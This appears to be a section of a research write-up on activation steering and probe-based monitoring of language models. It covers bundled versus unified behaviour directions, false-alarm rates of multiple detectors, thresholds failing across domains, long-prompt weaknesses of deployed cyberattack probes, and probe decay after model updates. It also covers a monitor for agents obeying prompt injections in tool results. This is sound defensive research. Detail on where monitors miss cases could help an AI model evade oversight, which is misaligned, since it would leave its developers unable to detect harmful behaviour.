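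Subtracting the average direction to remove a general effect can make unrelated behaviours look opposed when there are only a few domains. If K directions are perpendicular and equal in length, subtracting their average leaves every pair with a cosine of −1/(K − 1). This is only −0.04 with 24 traits, but −0.33 with four domains. Models fine-tuned on neutral data avoid this problem because they give a separate estimate of the shared axis.

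Each artefact has at least one control that can expose it:

| Artefact | False verdict | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Wording gives away the label | Unity if the cues carry over, fragmentation if they reverse | Train a text classifier on the same source data and test it on the same target |
| Framing of the prompts | Unity if domains share it, fragmentation if they don't | Combine several framings with identical task text; shuffle the labels |
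| Accompanying property | Unity if the relation holds in both domains, fragmentation if it reverses | Edit one property at a time; train on data where the two are uncorrelated |
| Format of the training data | Unity if domains share it, fragmentation if they don't | Rewrite the same content in another format |
| General effect of fine-tuning | Unity | Subtract the change caused by neutral training data |
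| Behaviour and activations measured on different prompts | Fragmentation | Measure both on the same prompts |
| Sampling noise | Fragmentation | Compare with a split-half reference |
| Shared comparison set | Unity | Give each domain its own matched negatives |
| Choice of layer, or harder examples in one domain | Fragmentation | Test every layer; match difficulty |

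## What a bundle changes for steering, probing and monitoring

If a behaviour is a bundle, several vectors or probes may work better than one, but they need more data and often a way to choose between them. Several detectors also raise more false alarms than a single detector.

### Why an averaged vector fails some domains

In the constructed bundle of four perpendicular directions of length 1, the averaged steering vector has a component of 0.25 along each direction. A researcher has to add the vector at four times its normal strength to push an example by the full length of its own direction. Doing so also pushes the example just as far along the other three directions, which may change other behaviours or make the text incoherent.

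Unequal domain sizes add to the problem. If 70% of the examples come from one domain and 10% from each of the others, the components are 0.7 and 0.1. A steering strength that suits the largest domain then gives the others only a seventh of the push they need.

A steering vector can push some domains the wrong way if their directions partly oppose each other. For example, steering "towards true" with a vector built mostly from affirmative statements could push negated statements towards false. For the same reason, a probe trained on such a mixture can rank false negated statements above true ones.

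Using a separate vector for each domain avoids these problems if a selector picks the right one for each input. If the K domains have perpendicular directions, an averaged vector scaled to length 1 has a component of 1/√K along each direction. A domain's own vector, also of length 1, has a component of 1 along its own direction and 0 along the others. Separate vectors therefore have a larger average effect than the averaged vector only if the selector is right more than 1/√K of the time, or more than half the time for four domains.

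It makes sense to measure one steering vector's effect in every domain before building several. Nearly all the directions for 11 kinds of refusal made models refuse in much the same way, so different directions don't always require different steering vectors. A direction that can be used to detect a behaviour in every domain may still steer poorly in all of them, as with the general truth direction in Llama 3.1 8B.

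### Picking a vector for each input

*IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that chooses a steering direction to suit each input. The method steers the attention heads whose activations best separate positive from negative examples. For each head, k-means divides the positive activations and the negative activations into the same number of clusters, from two to six. The method then pairs each negative cluster with a positive one. Each pair gives a direction, and the method chooses the pairing that makes these directions most similar. As the model generates text, one version of IDEEA uses the direction most aligned with the current activation, and another uses the direction of the nearest cluster.

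Wang and colleagues tested six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on TruthfulQA, grading answers for truthfulness and for whether they gave any information. They compared IDEEA with several methods that treat every input alike. One adds a single difference of means at each selected head, and another, called SEA, applies the same projections to every activation. The table averages the scores over the six models, using the version of IDEEA that picks the most closely aligned direction:

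| Method | Truthful | Informative | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 87% | 73% | 60% |
| One vector per head | 90% | 76% | 66% |
| SEA | 90% | 81% | 71% |
| IDEEA | 90% | 85% | 75% |

All three methods made the models about equally truthful, but the models gave more informative answers with IDEEA. This matters because the grader counts "I have no comment" as truthful. In Llama 2 7B, IDEEA reduced such refusals from 37% of answers to 8%, while truthfulness stayed about the same.

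Wang and colleagues report that IDEEA improved the combined score by an average of 34.2% over the unsteered models, compared with 17.4% for SEA. Much of the difference comes from Gemma 2 2B, whose score doubled from 0.28 to 0.57 with IDEEA and fell slightly with SEA. Without that model, the average improvements are 20% for IDEEA and 21% for SEA. Among the other behaviours tested in Llama 3 8B, IDEEA was the best method for turning left-leaning statements into right-leaning ones, but adding a single sparse autoencoder feature worked better for avoiding toxic replies.

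These gains don't establish that truthfulness is a bundle. The method is biased towards directions that are similar to each other, so it may be making small local corrections to one shared direction. In all six models, a variant that chose the number of clusters from the data did worse than a similar one with a fixed number. That would be surprising if the clusters were natural parts of truthfulness, although the researchers had tuned the fixed number for steering performance. Steering with random groups of the same size would be a useful control.

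The method takes little compute to set up. For a 7B model, collecting the activations takes about five minutes on one GPU, and clustering and matching take under 30 minutes on an ordinary processor for each number of clusters tried. Choosing the settings takes far more compute, because testing each one requires generating and grading new answers. Reproducing all the reported experiments would take about 1,200 GPU-hours.

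### When one vector is worth keeping

A single vector can also appear to fail because researchers add it at the wrong layer or strength. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, searched for the best layer and strength for 20 concepts in three models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. When they searched only the 15 layers where difference vectors agreed most, they needed an average of 8.2 trials instead of 13.7 to come within 5% of the best result. Each trial involves generating and grading 100 replies, so steering several domains separately would multiply this work.

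They also measured whether a concept's direction changes from one question to another. For each concept, they applied five pairs of contrasting prompts to 100 questions. They divided the average cosine between difference vectors from the same question by the average over all pairs of difference vectors, and called the ratio granularity. A higher ratio means the direction depends more on the question. Steering tended to work less well for concepts with higher granularity, with a correlation of −0.46.

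However, the changes in direction seem modest. If each question belonged to one of the four directions in the constructed bundle, granularity would be about 4. The highest value among the 60 combinations of model and concept was 1.30. Prompt wording that recurs across questions can lower the ratio, so a low value doesn't rule out a bundle, but none of the concepts looks like four cleanly separate ones.

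Robertson and colleagues also tried a form of clustering that still gives one vector. It averages only the directions from the largest set of prompt pairs whose directions all have cosines above 0.7 with each other. A pilot of ten comparisons per concept selected this method for 6 of the 60 combinations. The largest gain was 3.19 points out of 100, for making Gemma 2 2B hallucinate, and the other gains were between 0 and 1.6. For the same concept in Gemma 3 27B, clustering lowered the score by 1.34 points, even though the prompt pairs also gave differing directions in that model.

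The pilot added about 12 evaluations per concept. The disagreement between prompts didn't predict whether clustering would help, so it is better to decide whether to cluster with a steering test than from the geometry alone. The experiment doesn't show whether separate vectors for separate domains would help, because discarding the minority of prompts leaves out any domain that only those prompts represent.

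### One probe, several probes or a selector

For probing, the choice depends partly on how much labelled data each domain has. A joint probe learns from all of it, while a separate probe learns only from its own domain. We can work out the trade-off for the constructed example with four domains, 8,192 dimensions, a separation d′ of 4 and equal noise in every direction. The table gives the AUROC of a difference-of-means probe, including the error from estimating its direction:

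| Examples per class in each domain | Structure | Joint probe | Separate probe for each domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | One shared direction | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 50 | Four perpendicular directions | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | One shared direction | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | Four perpendicular directions | 0.84 | 0.98 |

With little data, separate probes do better than a single probe if the behaviour is fragmented and worse if it is unified. With plenty of data, they do almost as well as a single probe even when the direction is shared. The number of examples needed will differ for real activations, which vary mostly along relatively few dimensions, but the trade-off remains.

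Separate probes also need a rule for combining or choosing between them. A selector can identify the domain and apply the matching probe, but it needs examples labelled by domain and may choose the wrong probe. Another option is to take the highest score from any probe. With four perfectly estimated directions, this gives an AUROC of about 0.99, compared with 0.92 for the joint probe, if each probe responds only to positive examples from its own domain. But real probes often respond outside their domain, as the deception probe did to fiction.

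None of these arrangements can detect the behaviour in an unseen domain where it has its own direction. If the new domain shares a direction with the old ones, a joint probe trained on varied data has the best chance of detecting the behaviour there. A selector has to assign the new domain to an old one, so its result depends on a choice it wasn't trained to make. The selector should be able to flag cases that fit none of its domains and pass them to the joint probe.

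Knowing the domain can still help, as Natarajan and colleagues found when they matched probes to types of deception.

### Ten detectors and their false alarms

A monitor has to turn scores into alarms, and each additional detector is another chance to raise a false one. If each of n independent detectors flags a share p of harmless cases, the share that at least one of them flags is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

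If ten detectors each flag 1% of harmless cases and their mistakes are independent, together they flag 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% of harmless cases. To keep the total at 1%, each detector's rate has to be about 0.1%. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, notes that without assuming independence, the total for n detectors with rate p can be anywhere between p and np. For ten detectors at 1%, the total is 1% if they all make the same mistakes and 10% if their mistakes never overlap.

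A stricter threshold also catches fewer real cases. If scores are normally distributed and the two classes' means are 4 standard deviations apart, a detector catches 95% of positives at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but only 82% at 0.1%. When the total false-alarm rate is fixed, adding a detector means setting stricter thresholds for the others, so it is worthwhile only if the new detector catches more real cases than the others lose.

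Agents make the problem worse because a monitor may check them at every step. Ten detectors, each with a 0.1% false alarm rate, would raise a false alarm in 18% of harmless tasks if each task had 20 independent steps. Steps in the same task resemble each other, so the figure may be lower. Measuring false alarms per task is therefore better than calculating them from the rate per step.

Setting such strict thresholds takes many harmless cases. Gao shows that guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of at most α with 95% confidence requires at least log 0.05 / log(1 − α) independent cases. This is 59 cases for a rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. A researcher can avoid needing 2,995 cases by putting the ten detectors' scores on a common scale and setting one threshold for the highest score. The guarantee then applies to the combined system, so 299 cases are enough for a total false-alarm rate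 of 1%.

A monitor with a high AUROC can still fail as an alarm. Gao tested whether a monitor could predict when a Qwen2.5-7B agent would carry out a malicious instruction it had just read in a tool result. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.922. In a test with ten attempts per case, and a threshold meant to raise false alarms in 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% to 20.0% on the test data. Gao had planned for at least 40 unsafe cases and therefore considers the test too small to be conclusive.

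### Thresholds that fail in another domain

Moving to a new domain can ruin a threshold without affecting the AUROC. Suppose harmless cases in domain A have an average score of 0 and harmful ones an average of 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2 flags 2.3% of the harmless cases. If every score in domain B is 2 points higher, the same threshold flags half of the harmless cases there. The AUROC within B is still 0.998, because adding a constant doesn't change the order of the scores.

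Varshney simulated this problem for a probe applied to a model with rounded weights. Shifting all the scores left the AUROC unchanged but reduced accuracy from 0.735 to 0.550. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy. When the signal weakened instead, the AUROC fell too, and a new threshold recovered only 17% to 37% of the loss.

If a probe's AUROC is still high in a new domain, the probe probably needs a new threshold there. If the AUROC has fallen, the researcher needs new training data or a separate probe for that domain. The researcher can still use a single threshold for all domains by first adjusting the scores so that harmless cases have a similar distribution in each, but this requires knowing each case's domain.

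### Probes in deployed systems

Developers already use activation probes to monitor some of their models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe work behind the probes that Google DeepMind deployed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested some of them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. They set the thresholds on short prompts:

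| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention, weighted average over tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest token scores, 20 scoring heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest average over windows of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

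A brief harmful request hardly affects an average over hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. This is a simpler explanation for the first row than short and long attacks having different directions. Taking the highest score has the opposite problem, because a long prompt gives the probe many more chances to score high by accident. The window method largely solved both problems without any long training prompts. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

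No probe was best on every kind of prompt, so Kramár and colleagues also tried passing uncertain cases to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or the language model alone, though with wide error bars. This approach makes it more practical to use several probes together. If ten probes flag 9.6% of harmless cases and the language model wrongly confirms a tenth of those, the final false-alarm rate is about 1%. But the language model can't catch a harmful case that every probe passed as clearly harmless.

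Anthropic, the developer of Claude, also uses probes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports linear probes that add almost no computation and lead to refusals in only 0.1% of ordinary chats. According to *Section 3*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, probes monitor that model for three categories of cyber misuse. Anthropic's *Building Safeguards for Claude* describes running several language-model classifiers at once, each for a particular type of harm. Their false alarms add up in the same way as those of probes. A developer may use separate detectors because its policies differ between harms, so separate detectors aren't evidence that the model represents those harms separately.

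### When a joint probe is enough

A monitor has to detect a behaviour whether or not its forms share a mechanism. In the constructed bundle, when the separation is 4 and the total false-alarm rate is 1%, a joint probe detects 37% of positives and four separate probes detect 88%. When the separation is 8, the joint probe detects 95%, so four probes could add at most 5 percentage points. That may not justify using them, because the joint probe needs no selector and has only one threshold to maintain.

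*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes probes trained on synthetic conversations to recognise situations where a mistake could seriously harm the user. Their mean AUROC was above 0.91 on varied, realistic datasets that they had not been trained on. If the scores are normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.91 means catching about a third of positives at a false-alarm rate of 1%, or 73% at 10%. Such a probe is therefore more useful as the first stage of a cascade, as the paper recommends, than as the only monitor.

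A reasonable approach is to start with a joint probe, measure how many positives it catches in each domain at the chosen threshold, and add a separate probe only for domains where it misses too many. These probes may still fail on an unseen domain, so the leave-one-domain-out test is still necessary.

### Checking probes after a model update

A probe can become less reliable when developers update the model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four properties on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied them unchanged to updated versions. The probes' AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 0.8% to 3.3% of cases after the weights were rounded, depending on the method, and in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning.

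Across all updates, the refusal probe had large drops in 7.9% of cases, while the probe that detects private information had them in 57.1%. Parts of a bundle may therefore deteriorate at different rates, and an average over domains could hide a failure in one of them. AUROC can also hide losses. For high-stakes conversations, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the share of positives caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 12 percentage points.

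Retraining recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the information was usually still there. Duan also tried a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same texts through the old and new models and learns a map from the new activations to the old ones, so that the original probe can be used on them. This recovered at least half of the lost AUROC in all 111 cases that needed repair. One map can serve every probe at the same layer. Each probe's threshold still needs checking, because a probe's scores can shift without changing its AUROC.

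### What a probe report should contain

Gao proposes specifying eight things for any monitor, including its target, when it reads the activations and what counts as one case. Combined with Varshney's advice on cosines and the tests for a bundle, this suggests that a report should give:

- the definition of the behaviour, the exact model version, the layer and tokens, and the method of combining token scores
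- the number of examples in each domain and the AUROC for every pair of training and test domains, including domains left out of a joint probe
- a split-half reference for every cosine between directions, with the number of examples and dimensions
- the threshold, the harmless data used to set it, and the rates of detection and false alarms in each domain
- the false-alarm rate for the whole system, per conversation or task
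- the performance of a text classifier that has the same information at the same time
- the costs of running the monitor and reviewing its alarms, and the results after any model update
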